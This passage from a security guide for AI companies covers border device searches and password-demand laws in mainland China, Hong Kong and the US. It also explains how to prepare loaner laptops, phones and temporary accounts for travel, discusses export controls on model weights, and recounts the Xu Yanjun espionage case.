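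The denial also covers only one ministry. Border police and customs officers work for other agencies, and travellers have seen both check phones. A Hong Kong resident told Radio Free Asia that she had watched two border guards in Shenzhen go through a woman's phone and ask whether she had any others. She had recently seen similar checks at airports in Nanjing and Hangzhou. A Shanghai resident saw customs officers at the city's international airport look through a man's phone and then let him go. Both accounts date from before July 2024, so the new procedures did not cause these checks. The accounts are good evidence that spot checks happen, but they don't show how often.

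The ordinary police have separate rules that cover passwords in more detail. Under draft police rules on electronic evidence (2026), which would replace the 2018 rules, officers who have opened a case would first ask the holder for the password. If the holder refuses, a police chief at county level or above could authorise "corresponding measures" to obtain it, as long as officers inform the holder or have a witness present. If evidence could be destroyed in the meantime, officers could act first and get approval within 24 hours. The draft does not define the measures, so a traveller who refuses may gain very little time.

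The draft also indicates that police can use extraction tools to recover deleted files and, with approval, install forensic software on the device. They can log in to servers outside China with credentials that a suspect provides, so they could use a live login to reach a code repository in California. Source code is among the data they may collect.

Under the draft, officers who find a running device should separate the suspect from it and should not switch it off until they know whether that would lose data. They may also extract data on the spot from running systems that would need a password once shut down. Chinese investigators evidently prefer to find devices switched on, so travellers have good reason to switch theirs off before arriving.

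### Hong Kong

Hong Kong police gained the power to demand passwords on 23 March 2026. The city's chief executive and its national security committee made the rules granting this power without a vote in the legislature, under Article 43 of the National Security Law that Beijing imposed in 2020. Legislators received the text with an explanatory paper, the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *2026 Implementation Rules for Amending the Implementation Rules for Article 43* (2026).

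Hong Kong police could already search a device if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that it held evidence of an offence endangering national security. They can now also require a "specified person" to unlock it. This can be a suspect or anyone an officer reasonably believes owns, holds or controls the device, has permission to use it, has used it, or knows the password. A company's IT administrator in Hong Kong could therefore be required to unlock a visiting colleague's laptop, even if police don't suspect the administrator of anything.

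Refusal without a reasonable excuse carries up to one year in prison and a fine of HK$100,000, about US$12,800. The rules do not list reasonable excuses, but once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise one, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A traveller who does not know a password would presumably rely on this defence.

Under the rules, neither the risk of self-incrimination nor a duty of confidentiality is an excuse for refusing to comply. *Hong Kong* (Muller, 2026) points out that excluding confidentiality as an excuse affects journalists, doctors and lawyers. It equally affects an engineer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement with an AI company.

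If people say, before handing over a device's password, that providing it might incriminate them, prosecutors generally cannot use the fact that they provided it as evidence against them. Police must explain this before taking the password. Prosecutors can still use whatever police find on the device.

Police can decrypt and copy evidence "accessible by means of" a device, and Mayer Brown's *Traveling Abroad?* (2026) notes that the rules set no limit on cloud data. If a phone is logged in to a company's email or document system, police can look for evidence there too. Company lawyers can claim legal privilege over seized documents, but they must apply to the High Court and meet a series of deadlines, most of them 14 days. They lose the relevant part of the claim if they fail to help police decrypt the material.

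Two official accounts of these rules seem at first to conflict. On 26 March, the US consulate warned in OSAC's *Security Alert* (2026), a notice on a State Department security site, that refusing to give police a password was now a crime. It said this applied to everyone in Hong Kong, including passengers "just transiting" the airport. On 27 March, the Hong Kong government (HKSAR Government, 2026) condemned what it called misleading descriptions of the rules by foreign critics. It said police normally need a magistrate's warrant and cannot ask people on the street at random for their phones and passwords.

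The consulate is right that the rules cover foreigners and transit passengers, since they exempt neither group. But its alert doesn't mention that police can demand a password only if they have grounds to suspect that the device holds evidence of a national security offence and have legal authority to search it. Refusing an officer's casual request is not an offence under these rules.

The government is right about both conditions, but its assurance about warrants applies only "under normal circumstances". The rules let police search without a warrant when getting one is not reasonably practicable, and the duty to provide a password applies to those searches too. When the original rules came out in 2020, the HKSAR Government said that an assistant commissioner of police or a more senior officer could authorise such an urgent search. A two-hour layover could well qualify, because the passenger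 might be gone before a magistrate could issue a warrant. Transit passengers are unlikely to face a demand, but those who do may be less likely than other travellers to see a warrant.

The government also argues, unconvincingly, that the change adds no interference with privacy because police could already search and decrypt the same devices. Officials write in their own paper that, without a power to demand passwords, police might be unable to obtain crucial evidence. Good encryption could therefore defeat a lawful search before March 2026, but an owner who now refuses to hand over a password risks prison. How often police use the power is unknown. Mayer Brown noted in April 2026 that Hong Kong had not yet reported any figures.

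### The United States

US officers need much less to start a search. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches, but courts have long recognised an exception that lets officers inspect belongings at the border without a warrant. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applies the exception to electronic devices under a directive it updated in January 2026. Officers can search travellers leaving the country as well as those arriving, according to EB5 Insights, an immigration law blog. The law firm Steptoe says they can also search travellers at the foreign airports where US officers clear passengers before departure.

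In a basic search, an officer looks through the device by hand and needs no suspicion. In an advanced search, the officer connects equipment that can copy or analyse the contents. An advanced search requires a supervisor's approval and either reasonable suspicion of an offence that CBP deals with or a national security concern. Under the 2026 directive, connecting equipment only to get into a device does not count as an advanced search. An officer may therefore be able to use an unlocking tool on a phone without the suspicion needed to copy it.

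The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), a running record of US border measures, lists other changes to the directive. It now names flash drives, SIM cards and smart watches among the devices officers can search, and adds the transnational theft of proprietary information to the offences that searches are meant to detect. An AI researcher of any nationality who flies out of San Francisco with an employer's training code on a laptop may therefore have to explain it to an officer, even if the employer approved.

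Officers may look only at what is on the device itself, and they disconnect it from the network before they start. But phones and laptops keep local copies of many emails and documents, which officers can still read. They can also read trade secrets, though they have to treat them as confidential.

Refusing to unlock a device is not a crime, but CBP expects travellers to present devices in a condition that allows inspection. Officers can detain a locked device, normally for up to five days, and can get extensions. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), a US legal advocacy group, reports that under the previous directive some people waited weeks or months to get their devices back. Officers can turn away foreign visitors for keeping a phone locked, but not US citizens.

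CBP generally has to delete copied data within about 21 days unless it has probable cause to believe that the data is illegal or evidence of an offence, according to Steptoe. The officers' notes can stay in its systems. The Pacific Legal Foundation notes that data CBP kept under its previous directive could remain on file for up to 15 years. That data could also contribute to the risk profiles that officers use to select people for closer inspection, making another search more likely.

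US courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant for phone searches at the border. Seven federal appeals courts have allowed warrantless searches, while the Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant in at least some circumstances. The Ninth Circuit covers California and Washington state, including the San Francisco and Seattle airports.

On 17 September 2026 the Second Circuit, which includes New York, ruled for the government in *United States v. Alisigwe*, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The defendant had relied on *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, but the panel declined to extend that decision to the border. Judge Lee agreed with the outcome but not with the majority's view that phone searches at the border are "routine" and need no suspicion. George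 Anibowei, an immigration lawyer whose phone officers have searched at least five times, has asked the Supreme Court to take up the question.

The split matters mainly at trial, when a defendant tries to have evidence thrown out. It does little to help an AI company, whose main concern is that an officer may read or copy its files.

### How likely a US search is

In fiscal year 2025, CBP processed more than 419 million travellers and searched 55,318 devices, up from 47,047 the year before. That is roughly one search for every 7,600 travellers. Only 4,396 of the searches were advanced, about one for every 95,000 travellers.

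This average understates the risk to anyone officers have a reason to select. The 419 million includes people who cross a land border every week for work or shopping, and officers rarely have a reason to stop them. About 3% of travellers go on to secondary inspection, where officers question them further or examine their belongings. If all the searches happened there, the rate among those travellers was about one in 230.

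Officers choose some people at random and others for specific reasons. According to Steptoe, CBP's published reasons include incomplete documents, earlier violations and a name that matches a person of interest in a government database. Travel to countries that the US government regards as problematic may also draw attention. Foreigners accounted for about 75% of the searches in 2025. Searches of Chinese nationals' devices rose by 66% in 2019, to 1,147. In April 2026 the Chinese authorities urged travellers to avoid Seattle's airport after US officers there refused entry to 20 scholars.

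No published figure shows how often officers search AI researchers' devices, but the rate for some could be far above the average of one in 7,600 arrivals. In a hypothetical case where officers are 100 times as likely as average to search a certain Chinese researcher's devices, the risk is about one in 76 on each arrival, and the chance of at least one search over ten trips is 1 − (75/76)^10, or about 12%. An employer should plan for a risk that high, even though it can reasonably ignore the average one.

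### Britain and Singapore

Hong Kong officials defend their rules by pointing out that other countries have similar laws. In the United Kingdom, Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allows the authorities to require someone to decrypt data during an investigation. Refusal can lead to up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. The Terrorism Act 2000 separately allows officers at British ports to stop and question passengers without suspicion.

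Singapore, where companies often hold meetings they would rather not hold in China, has comparable powers in sections 39 and 40 of its Criminal Procedure Code. The Hong Kong Legislative Council paper also cites Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. The duty to unlock devices is comparable in these countries, and the main difference is in the offences police may be investigating. Hong Kong's national security offences include subversion and collusion with foreign forces, and human rights groups accuse the authorities of using them to suppress dissent. Because other countries have similar unlocking laws, an AI company's staff need to know what to do at any border, including those of friendly countries.

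### What to do at the desk

Travellers should log out of company accounts before they leave home and switch their devices off completely before they reach the border. If an officer wants a device switched on, the traveller should put it in airplane mode before doing anything else with it. Travellers also need a paper card with the phone numbers of the company's security line, a lawyer and their consulate, since the officer may have taken their phone.

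When an officer asks for a device or a password, the traveller should ask politely whether this is a request or an order, and on what authority. In Hong Kong, that means asking whether there is a warrant and, if not, which senior officer authorised the search. In mainland China, it means asking whether there is an inspection notice. US officers may hand over a printed sheet that explains the search. Travellers should not argue at length or hold on to a device that an officer is trying to take.

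The company should decide before the trip whether the traveller will unlock, so that a tired employee does not have to weigh protecting a trade secret against the risk of prison. US citizens returning home can refuse and will still get in, though they may face a long delay and lose the device for a while. Foreign visitors to the United States who refuse may be denied entry. In Hong Kong, nobody should refuse a lawful demand except on a lawyer's advice. In mainland China, travellers who refuse may be penalised, and officers may still get into the device. The sensible default for AI staff is therefore to unlock, with a possible exception for US citizens returning home with something worth protecting.

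A nearly empty device makes this default much easier to accept. The harm from unlocking depends on what the device holds and can reach, but the penalty for refusing is the same whatever is on it, so a traveller carrying only a slide deck and a hotel booking rarely has a reason to refuse. Mayer Brown describes dedicated travel devices as a recognised way to limit exposure, not a means of evading inspection. The device should never have held anything sensitive, because officers may be able to recover deleted files.

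Steptoe advises travellers who agree to unlock a device to type the password themselves, so that officers are less likely to store it. Travellers should also point out any legally privileged files. At the US border, officers then have to consult the agency's lawyers before reading those files, though the rest of the search can continue. In Hong Kong, anyone who wants protection against self-incrimination has to claim it before giving the password.

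Deceiving officers about a device is worse than refusing to unlock it. Some encryption software can create a hidden partition, a section of the drive that opens only with a second password, so the owner can give officers the first password and show them harmless files. Steptoe warns that US officers may treat this as a false statement or obstruction, either of which can be a serious federal crime. In Hong Kong, knowingly or recklessly giving police false or misleading information about a device carries up to three years in prison and a HK$500,000 fine, compared with one year and HK$100,000 for refusing. Under the Chinese draft, police who seize a device can ask directly about encrypted containers and self-destruct functions, so the owner may have to either disclose them or lie.

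Wiping a device during an inspection is just as dangerous. When officers at Atlanta airport asked to search the phone of Samuel Turnick, a US citizen, he gave them a passcode that erased it, according to a New York Times report that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises. Prosecutors charged him with felony obstruction, in one of the first known cases of its kind. If he had refused to unlock the phone, officers would probably have kept it for a few days.

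An employee whose access the company has suspended can tell an officer who asks to see the company's code repository that the account no longer works and that only colleagues at home can restore it, provided both statements are true. In Hong Kong, this might also count as a reasonable excuse, though no court is known to have tested it.

As soon as the inspection ends, the traveller should write down:

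- the time, the place, and the officers' agency, names and badge numbers
- the legal authority they gave and the questions they asked
- which devices they handled, for how long, and whether any left the traveller's sight
- which passwords the traveller gave and which apps or accounts the officers opened
- whether they connected a cable or installed anything

If officers keep a device, the traveller should ask for a receipt, which at the US border is Form 6051D. In mainland China, officers who take a device elsewhere to inspect it must draw up a list, and the traveller should ask for a copy.

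The traveller should first call the company's security line, from a phone the officers have not touched. The security team can cancel the device's logins within minutes and tell the traveller whether to keep using it. If officers detain the traveller or threaten arrest, the traveller should contact the lawyer and the consulate before the company. A US traveller in Hong Kong, for example, should ask for the US consulate general.

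## Preparing loaner laptops, phones and accounts

Before a trip, IT staff can limit the files stored on each device and the services it can open. The accounts matter more than the hardware, because a login gives access to everything its owner has permission to see, not just the files on the laptop.

### Choosing what to take

Travellers can take no device, a loaner with no company access, a loaner with access to a few services, or their own device with extra protection.

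The safest option is to take no device. ODNI's *Counterintelligence Tips*, from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, advises, "If you can do without the device, don't take it." This suits a short meeting, or a talk if the organisers can load the slides in advance. Leaving a laptop at home is more practical than leaving a phone, which visitors to China need for many everyday payments. However, someone without a laptop may check work email on a hotel computer, which the University of Bath's *Keeping information safe when travelling on business to high-risk destinations* tells staff never to do.

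A loaner with no company access suits most conference speakers, including engineers who normally have access to model weights. *Travel Abroad IT Restrictions and Accommodations*, from the US university UNCP, describes a similar arrangement. Travellers set up a new personal email account, carry a cheap phone and throw it away at the US airport on their return, and never connect the loaner to the internal network. The main drawback is a week without work email.

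Some travellers, such as an executive negotiating a contract with a partner, can't manage that and need a loaner that reaches a few services. The University at Albany has travellers list the services they will need, which gives administrators a basis for refusing access to others. The University of Nebraska's *IT International Travel Information and Guidance* limits remote access to what the trip requires. Emory University (2024) offers loaners that open a Windows desktop running on a remote server, so files can stay off the laptop. This protects those files if someone copies the laptop's drive, but an attacker who controls the laptop can still watch the screen and type commands, so the remote desktop needs narrow permissions too.

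The traveller's own device suits ordinary destinations, or work that no loaner can do. Even after a clean-up, it may hold traces of years of files and logins. *Safe Computing While Traveling Internationally*, from the US medical school UMass Chan, allows it in high-risk countries only if the head of department approves and security staff inspect the device first. They watch the account for unusual activity during the trip, then take the computer for up to two weeks to scan it and reinstall its software. A less strict February 2026 checklist from Central Washington University lets travellers take a clean device or clean their own.

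Government agencies broadly favour clean devices. The FBI advises travellers to leave their normal device at home where possible, according to Security Magazine. *Countries and Conferences*, published by the British agency CPNI (now the National Protective Security Authority, or NPSA), suggests taking devices that contain only essential information.

Institutions disagree about which destinations call for a loaner. Queen Mary University of London's *Travelling to a High Risk Country* and University of Exeter's *Cybersecurity & Travel Guidance* both follow Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in naming Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Harvard University's *International travel loaner devices* also lists Hong Kong and Macao. An AI company should include both too, since Hong Kong police can now demand passwords.

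Universities also disagree about whether the employer should manage the device. Queen Mary gives academics an unmanaged laptop for high-risk countries, while Bath can wipe its loaners remotely and Nebraska installs software that watches for attacks. If a laptop is unmanaged, the employer can't check remotely whether the user has switched off encryption or installed a risky app. A company can manage loaners without linking them to its main systems by using a separate management service only for them.

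### Building the laptop and phone

IT staff should choose recent models for loaners. CISA's *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024) recommends the latest hardware because older phones lack some security features that software updates cannot add. CISA wrote the guidance for senior officials after Chinese state hackers broke into telephone networks, and updated it in November 2025, according to BGR's *7 CISA Security Rules Every Android User Should Know*. Before lending a device, IT staff should also reinstall the operating system completely, because deleting the last user's files can leave data and malware behind.

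The next step is to update the firmware, the low-level software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. Malware in the firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system. Queen Mary tells staff to install all updates, including firmware, on a network they trust before they leave. On a five-day trip, the traveller can then ignore update prompts unless the security team confirms that one is urgent.

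IT staff then turn on full-disk encryption and require a password before the laptop starts. By default, a security chip in many Windows laptops releases the encryption key at start-up without a password. Central Washington University suggests a PIN of at least six characters for the lock screen, which is reasonable on a phone because the hardware limits guessing. A six-character PIN is too short for a laptop drive that an attacker may copy. Six digits give only a million combinations, which an attacker testing 1,000 a second can try in 17 minutes. Six words picked at random from a list of 7,776 give about 2.2 × 10^23 combinations, which would take about seven million years to try at a billion guesses a second.

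The University of British Columbia leaves encryption off loaners for China and Hong Kong "due to Chinese regulations", but its *Technology Considerations when Travelling Overseas* (2025) doesn't name the regulations. Bath issues encrypted loaners for high-risk destinations, including China, though it warns that some countries prohibit visitors from bringing encrypted devices. A general ban in China seems unlikely, since iPhones sold in Shanghai encrypt their storage by default. Without encryption, anyone who removes a laptop's drive can read it and alter the system within minutes. A company should ask a Chinese lawyer to say in writing whether it can encrypt its loaners, and should encrypt them unless the lawyer says it can't, in which case the traveller should leave the laptop at home.

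On an iPhone, Lockdown Mode restricts features that spyware can exploit, for example by blocking most types of message attachment and some web technologies. CISA, Bath and NCSC's *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024) all recommend it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it at ISL4 for phones that staff use for work on insights. IT staff have to enrol the phone in the management system first, because Lockdown Mode blocks new enrolments. Bath also recommends Android's Lockdown Mode, but that mainly turns off fingerprint and face unlocking until the owner next enters the passcode. Android's closer equivalent is Advanced Protection. Travellers should use the phone in its restricted mode for a day before they leave, since some websites and conference apps may not work.

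RAND's ISL3 disables unused ports and bans USB drives on systems that handle insights, citing security controls from the US standards agency NIST. A travel laptop can follow the same rule and accept only its charger and the company's own display adapter. The traveller sends the slides to the organisers in advance to avoid plugging in a stranger's drive. ISL3 also turns off hibernation, which writes the contents of memory to the drive. IT staff can set a Windows laptop to shut down when the user closes the lid, which also removes the encryption key from memory. They should delete saved Wi-Fi networks and stop the device from joining networks automatically, so that it doesn't connect to a fake hotel network.

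Finally, IT staff copy over the slides, the itinerary and a few contacts. A full address book would show an intelligence service who works with whom. Slides can contain speaker notes, hidden slides or the spreadsheet behind a chart, so a fresh PDF is usually safer than the original file. The laptop should have no synced email, source code or chat history. Chats with colleagues and AI assistants often describe unpublished methods in plain language.

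The loaner should not have the traveller's usual password vault. CISA recommends keeping all passwords in a password manager, which is good advice at home, but anyone who steals the master password can then get the rest. Bath says some managers have a travel mode that removes vaults from a device unless the user has marked them as safe. A new vault with only the four or five passwords needed for the trip is simpler, and the traveller can open it for an officer without exposing anything else.

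### Accounts for the trip

A clean laptop doesn't stay clean if the traveller signs in to it with a normal company account. Suppose an engineer in Shanghai signs in to the browser to look up a restaurant's address. The browser may download saved passwords and history from the engineer's other computers. The same login may open email, chat, documents and code without another password, and the mail app may copy months of messages to the drive. An attacker who controls the laptop then gets all of this.

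UBC takes some precautions against this. Its loaners have a local account with no university login, and it tells travellers not to sign in to browsers for syncing. But travellers still use Outlook, OneDrive and Teams through the web. Web access means the laptop stores less, but an attacker can still open just as much while the traveller is logged in.

The safer method is to suspend the normal account and create a temporary one. Bath recommends a new email address for high-profile travellers, with a password they have never used. A trusted colleague at home reads their normal email and forwards only messages with no security implications. FISWG's *Foreign Travel Vulnerability*, a US counterintelligence handout, suggests an address with no connection to the company. This hides the employer's name, but if the address is with a public email provider, the company cannot monitor or close the account.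 A mailbox on a separate domain that the company controls is usually better.

University of Minnesota's *Technology Considerations When Traveling to China* suggests that travellers may want to forward all their email to a service they can open more easily in China. An AI company that did this would send its internal discussions to the device it expects an attacker to target. UNCP has travellers put their temporary email address in an out-of-office message, but that tells anyone who writes both the address and that the person is away. It is safer to give the address only to the people who need it.

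To suspend the traveller's account before departure, an administrator should end every session and revoke any keys that let programs act on the traveller's behalf, such as those for code repositories and cloud servers. Changing the password is not enough, because existing sessions and keys may continue to work. Automated jobs and AI agents running under the account will stop, so a colleague needs to take them over. The administrator should then try to open the code repository from the loaner and confirm that the attempt fails, as it would on any trip under RAND's ISL4.

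The temporary account should have its own FIDO hardware security key, and the traveller's usual key should stay at home. When the traveller logs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the key signs it with a secret that never leaves the key. The signature works only for the genuine site's address, so a fake login page cannot reuse it. CISA notes that users can be tricked into typing codes from an authenticator app into such a page. The travel tokens that many universities issue have the same weakness if they only display a code. Even a FIDO key doesn't protect a session token on a compromised laptop, so the temporary account also needs narrow permissions.

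Account recovery should not depend on the traveller's usual phone number. CISA warns that anyone with access to a phone company's network can read login codes sent by text message, and that services often keep text messages as a fallback even after the user sets up a stronger method. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Safe computing when traveling abroad* suggests generating backup codes before the trip. The traveller can carry two on paper, away from the laptop. If the traveller loses both, the help desk should call back on a number agreed in advance and restore only the temporary account, however urgent the request sounds.

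### Networks, VPNs and local apps

The simplest way to get online in China is to use a new SIM card from home with international roaming. The phone connects through a Chinese operator's masts, but its data normally travels back to the home operator before reaching the internet, so websites that China blocks tend to work. A Chinese SIM is cheaper, but its traffic goes through the country's filters and the buyer has to register a passport. With either SIM, the Chinese operator can see roughly where the phone is and may also be able to read text messages and listen to ordinary calls.

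CISA advises people at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, such as Signal, which the phone companies carrying them cannot read. UBC tells staff not to use apps like WhatsApp for university business, so travellers need a company-approved app that works on the roaming connection. They can use it for arrangements but should not discuss unpublished methods on it. ISL4 bans staff from sharing insights through any mobile messaging service, even an encrypted one, because encryption doesn't protect messages on a phone that an attacker controls.

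CISA advises against personal VPNs, which mainly shift trust from the internet provider to the VPN company, but it treats employer-required VPNs differently. The University of Alberta's *Travel and Access to University Resources* also advises against commercial services that bypass blocks, because the host country often has not authorised them.

The legal status of company VPNs in China is unclear, and Bath calls VPNs there a heavily regulated grey area. Its August 2025 guidance reports that no foreigner had been prosecuted for using one, but returning Chinese expatriates had been. A researcher with Chinese citizenship may therefore run a greater risk than an American colleague with the same laptop. CPNI's general travel advice is that countries normally permit VPNs but users must give the police access on request. A VPN that opens the whole company network could then become a serious liability.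 The company should get legal advice on the exact service it uses, and give the temporary account either a VPN that reaches only the services needed for the trip or no VPN.

UMass Chan also reports that travellers in China have lost their VPN connections for hours at a time. Its page appears to be several years old, but VPN blocking remains a risk. Travellers who have saved their slides and hotel details offline won't need to install an unapproved VPN the night before a talk.

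UBC tells travellers to install Alipay or WeChat Pay on their phones, both of which require a passport and a credit card to register. The apps are useful for everyday life in Shanghai, but Queen Mary advises against services whose operators a state could plausibly coerce. The traveller should therefore install them on a second phone that has no company account and no colleagues' contacts. The traveller should register before leaving, use a card with a low limit, and deny the apps access to contacts and the microphone where possible. If hosts want to exchange documents over WeChat, the traveller should move those conversations to the temporary email address.

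### When taking technology abroad is an export

US export law gives companies another reason to send staff abroad with very little data or remote access. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology and software as well as goods. Taking a controlled file to Shanghai on a laptop is an export even if nobody else opens it. Opening the file in a hotel there from a server in California is also an export, because a copy leaves the United States. Explaining controlled technology to a Chinese engineer counts too. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the related "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country.

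Most conference slides raise no export-control problem, because published research generally falls outside the EAR. Anything unpublished needs checking early, because an export licence can take weeks or months, as Florida State University warns its staff. SIU System's *SIU Clean Laptop Program* (2025) lists export-controlled data as one reason to travel with a clean laptop.

Two licence exceptions in the EAR cover many laptops. TMP (temporary exports) lets employees take company equipment abroad as a tool of their trade for up to a year, if they keep it under their "effective control". It can also cover technology they carry or open remotely, if they take precautions such as passwords and secure connections. Foreign employees can use this only for technology they are already authorised to receive. BAG (baggage) covers devices that travellers own. Both exceptions exclude some destinations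 and items, and neither allows travellers to share controlled technology with people they meet.

Under the EAR, a device locked in a hotel safe is still under effective control, but ODNI warns that hotel safes are never secure. A traveller can therefore comply with export law and still lose the data. The EAR exempts some end-to-end encrypted files, but not if someone intentionally stores them in China.

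The rules on model weights have changed several times since January 2025, when BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule included a new control on the weights of advanced unpublished models, initially those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS then told its officers not to enforce the rule. It was still on the books a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS has now formally repealed it.

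The repeal appears to be part of a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new controls on data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries. An American engineer who logs in to an employer's servers from Shanghai doesn't seem to be the target, but the employer should confirm this with its lawyers before allowing such access.

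The government can restrict a particular model at short notice, even without a general rule on weights. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did this and also required a licence to export either model to any country. An employee using one of them abroad when the order arrived would have had to stop immediately, so a company needs to be able to cut off access during a trip.

Answers from unreleased models can also be controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of a test for biological or cyber weapons risks, which could release controlled information to whoever runs it. An employee who ran such a test from Shanghai would bring the answers into China. Some weapons-related information falls under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations, to which the TMP and BAG exceptions do not apply. Staff should therefore have no access to unreleased models in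 high-risk countries, even if they never handle the weights.

### A five-day trip to Shanghai

In this example, an engineer who is a US citizen works for an American developer and normally has access to its model weights. The engineer is giving a 20-minute talk on published work at a conference in Shanghai that runs from Monday to Friday.

Three weeks before departure, the engineer requests the devices and lists the services the trip needs. Bath asks for three weeks' notice, Harvard for ten business days and UMass Chan for one week. The company's export staff check the slides, and the engineer then sends them to the organisers. A week before departure, IT staff hand over the devices below, and the engineer spends a day using them.

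| Item | What it holds | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Slides and a PDF copy, itinerary, 12 contacts, a vault with five passwords | Temporary mailbox, trip folder and video calls, all through the browser |
| Work phone, with a new US SIM and Lockdown Mode | Encrypted messaging with four colleagues, airline app, offline map | Temporary mailbox through the browser; internet for the laptop by cable |
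| Second phone, with a roaming SIM | Alipay, WeChat, a translation app, the hotel's address in Chinese | Local services only |
| Hardware security key | Login key for the temporary account | Temporary account only |
| Paper | Emergency numbers on one card, two backup codes on another | Nothing without the temporary account's password |

The engineer also takes a charger, cables and a display adapter, but no USB drives. The laptop's ports accept only these accessories and the work phone. The engineer leaves their usual phone, smart watch and work laptop at home.

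On Friday evening, after the engineer's last working day, an administrator suspends the normal account, ends its sessions and revokes its keys. The following permissions then apply until the engineer comes back and hands in the devices.

| Account or permission | Setting during the trip |
|---|---|
| Normal company login | Suspended |
| Normal email, calendar and chat | No access; a colleague reads the email and forwards harmless messages |
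| Internal documents and code | No access |
| Model weights and training servers | No access |
| Unreleased models and internal AI assistants | No access |
| Administrator rights and power to approve requests | Transferred to a colleague |
| Company VPN | No access |
| Temporary mailbox | Send and receive; no automatic forwarding; closes after the trip |
| Trip folder | Read and upload; contains only files for the conference |
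| Video calls | Join by invitation; no access to recordings or the staff directory |
| Alipay and WeChat | New accounts with a low-limit card |
| Personal email, cloud storage, banking and social media | Not signed in on any trip device |

Before leaving for the airport, the engineer signs out of the temporary account and switches everything off. In Shanghai, the engineer connects the laptop through the work phone to avoid hotel and conference Wi-Fi. On Wednesday, a partner asks for a document from the company's internal files. The engineer messages a colleague, who checks whether the document is suitable and, if so, puts a copy in the trip folder. If the colleague decides it isn't, the partner has to wait.

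Suppose an attacker copies every device and takes over the temporary account on Monday night. The attacker gets slides that the audience will see anyway, 12 contacts, the messages with four colleagues, a few days of email and the files in the trip folder. The attacker can also pose as the engineer in messages to those colleagues, and might ask one of them to restore the engineer's normal account or add a code file to the trip folder. So the colleagues need to know before the trip that they must refuse such requests, even if they recognise the engineer's voice on the phone.

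## Protecting devices in hotels and at the venue

When the engineer in Shanghai goes out to dinner, the laptop will either come along or stay in the hotel room. The best-known case of a state exploiting such dinners involved Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS). Xu was after aircraft engine technology rather than AI, but he approached engineers with an invitation to give a talk, which any AI researcher would find familiar.

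### The Xu Yanjun case

Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and other MSS officers invited aviation experts from foreign companies to give presentations in China, according to the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Xu* (2024). Xu paid for their travel and gave them more money after the talk. Chinese aviation specialists met Xu before each visit to learn which technology he wanted. They then met the guest, and afterwards assessed what they had obtained and what to ask for next. Xu usually posed as Qu Hui, an official of a provincial science association, and mostly chose people with connections to China.

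Some of these relationships took years to develop. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Spy Wanted GE’s Secrets, But the US Got China’s Instead* (2022) recounts that Arthur Gau, an engineer at the US company Honeywell, had made a series of trips to speak at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA) long before he met Xu. A longer extract of the same article, in Protothema's *A Chinese spy wanted GE’s secrets but the US got China’s instead* (2022), says that a man at the university paid for Gau's airfares and a Yangtze cruise for Gau's mother. The man then offered money for information about Honeywell projects, but Gau ignored the offer. The man got back in touch in 2014 and two years later introduced Gau to Xu, who gave Gau $3,000 in cash in his hotel room. In 2017 Gau returned to give a private lecture in a hotel room, having already emailed slides that contained algorithms and sensitive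 design data. He later told a judge that he had felt obligated because of the payment.

The case that led to Xu's arrest began on LinkedIn. In March 2017 a man who claimed to run NUAA's international exchange office invited David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, to give a presentation. Zheng specialised in composite fan blades, which no other company could make. He agreed to speak during a family visit and warned that he could not share GE's proprietary information. But he did not tell GE about the invitation, and he copied five export-controlled training files to his personal computer before he left.

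According to *Criminal Complaint* (Hull, 2018), the FBI affidavit in the case, Zheng had meals with Xu in Nanjing before and after the talk on 2 June and received $3,500. He then asked the university to delete its copies of his slides and sent back a version without the last page and some of the images. He had no way to check that anyone deleted the original.

The FBI questioned Zheng that November, and he agreed to cooperate. From then on, agents scripted his messages. In February 2018 Xu asked for a list of all the files on Zheng's company laptop and explained how to produce one. GE removed everything sensitive from the list before Zheng sent it. Xu liked the list and asked Zheng to bring the laptop on a business trip to Europe.

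Xu also asked whether Zheng could copy the files to a separate drive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), Zheng replied that some documents opened only when the laptop was connected to GE's network. Xu asked whether that meant the documents couldn't be read once they were brought back. An AI company can restrict its documents in the same way to make a copied laptop less useful.

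Bradley Hull, the FBI agent who wrote the affidavit, gave more detail in SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026). The MSS planned to collect the laptop in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris. The FBI moved the meeting to Brussels, where Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018. They found blank memory cards, a card reader, an empty hard drive and envelopes of cash.

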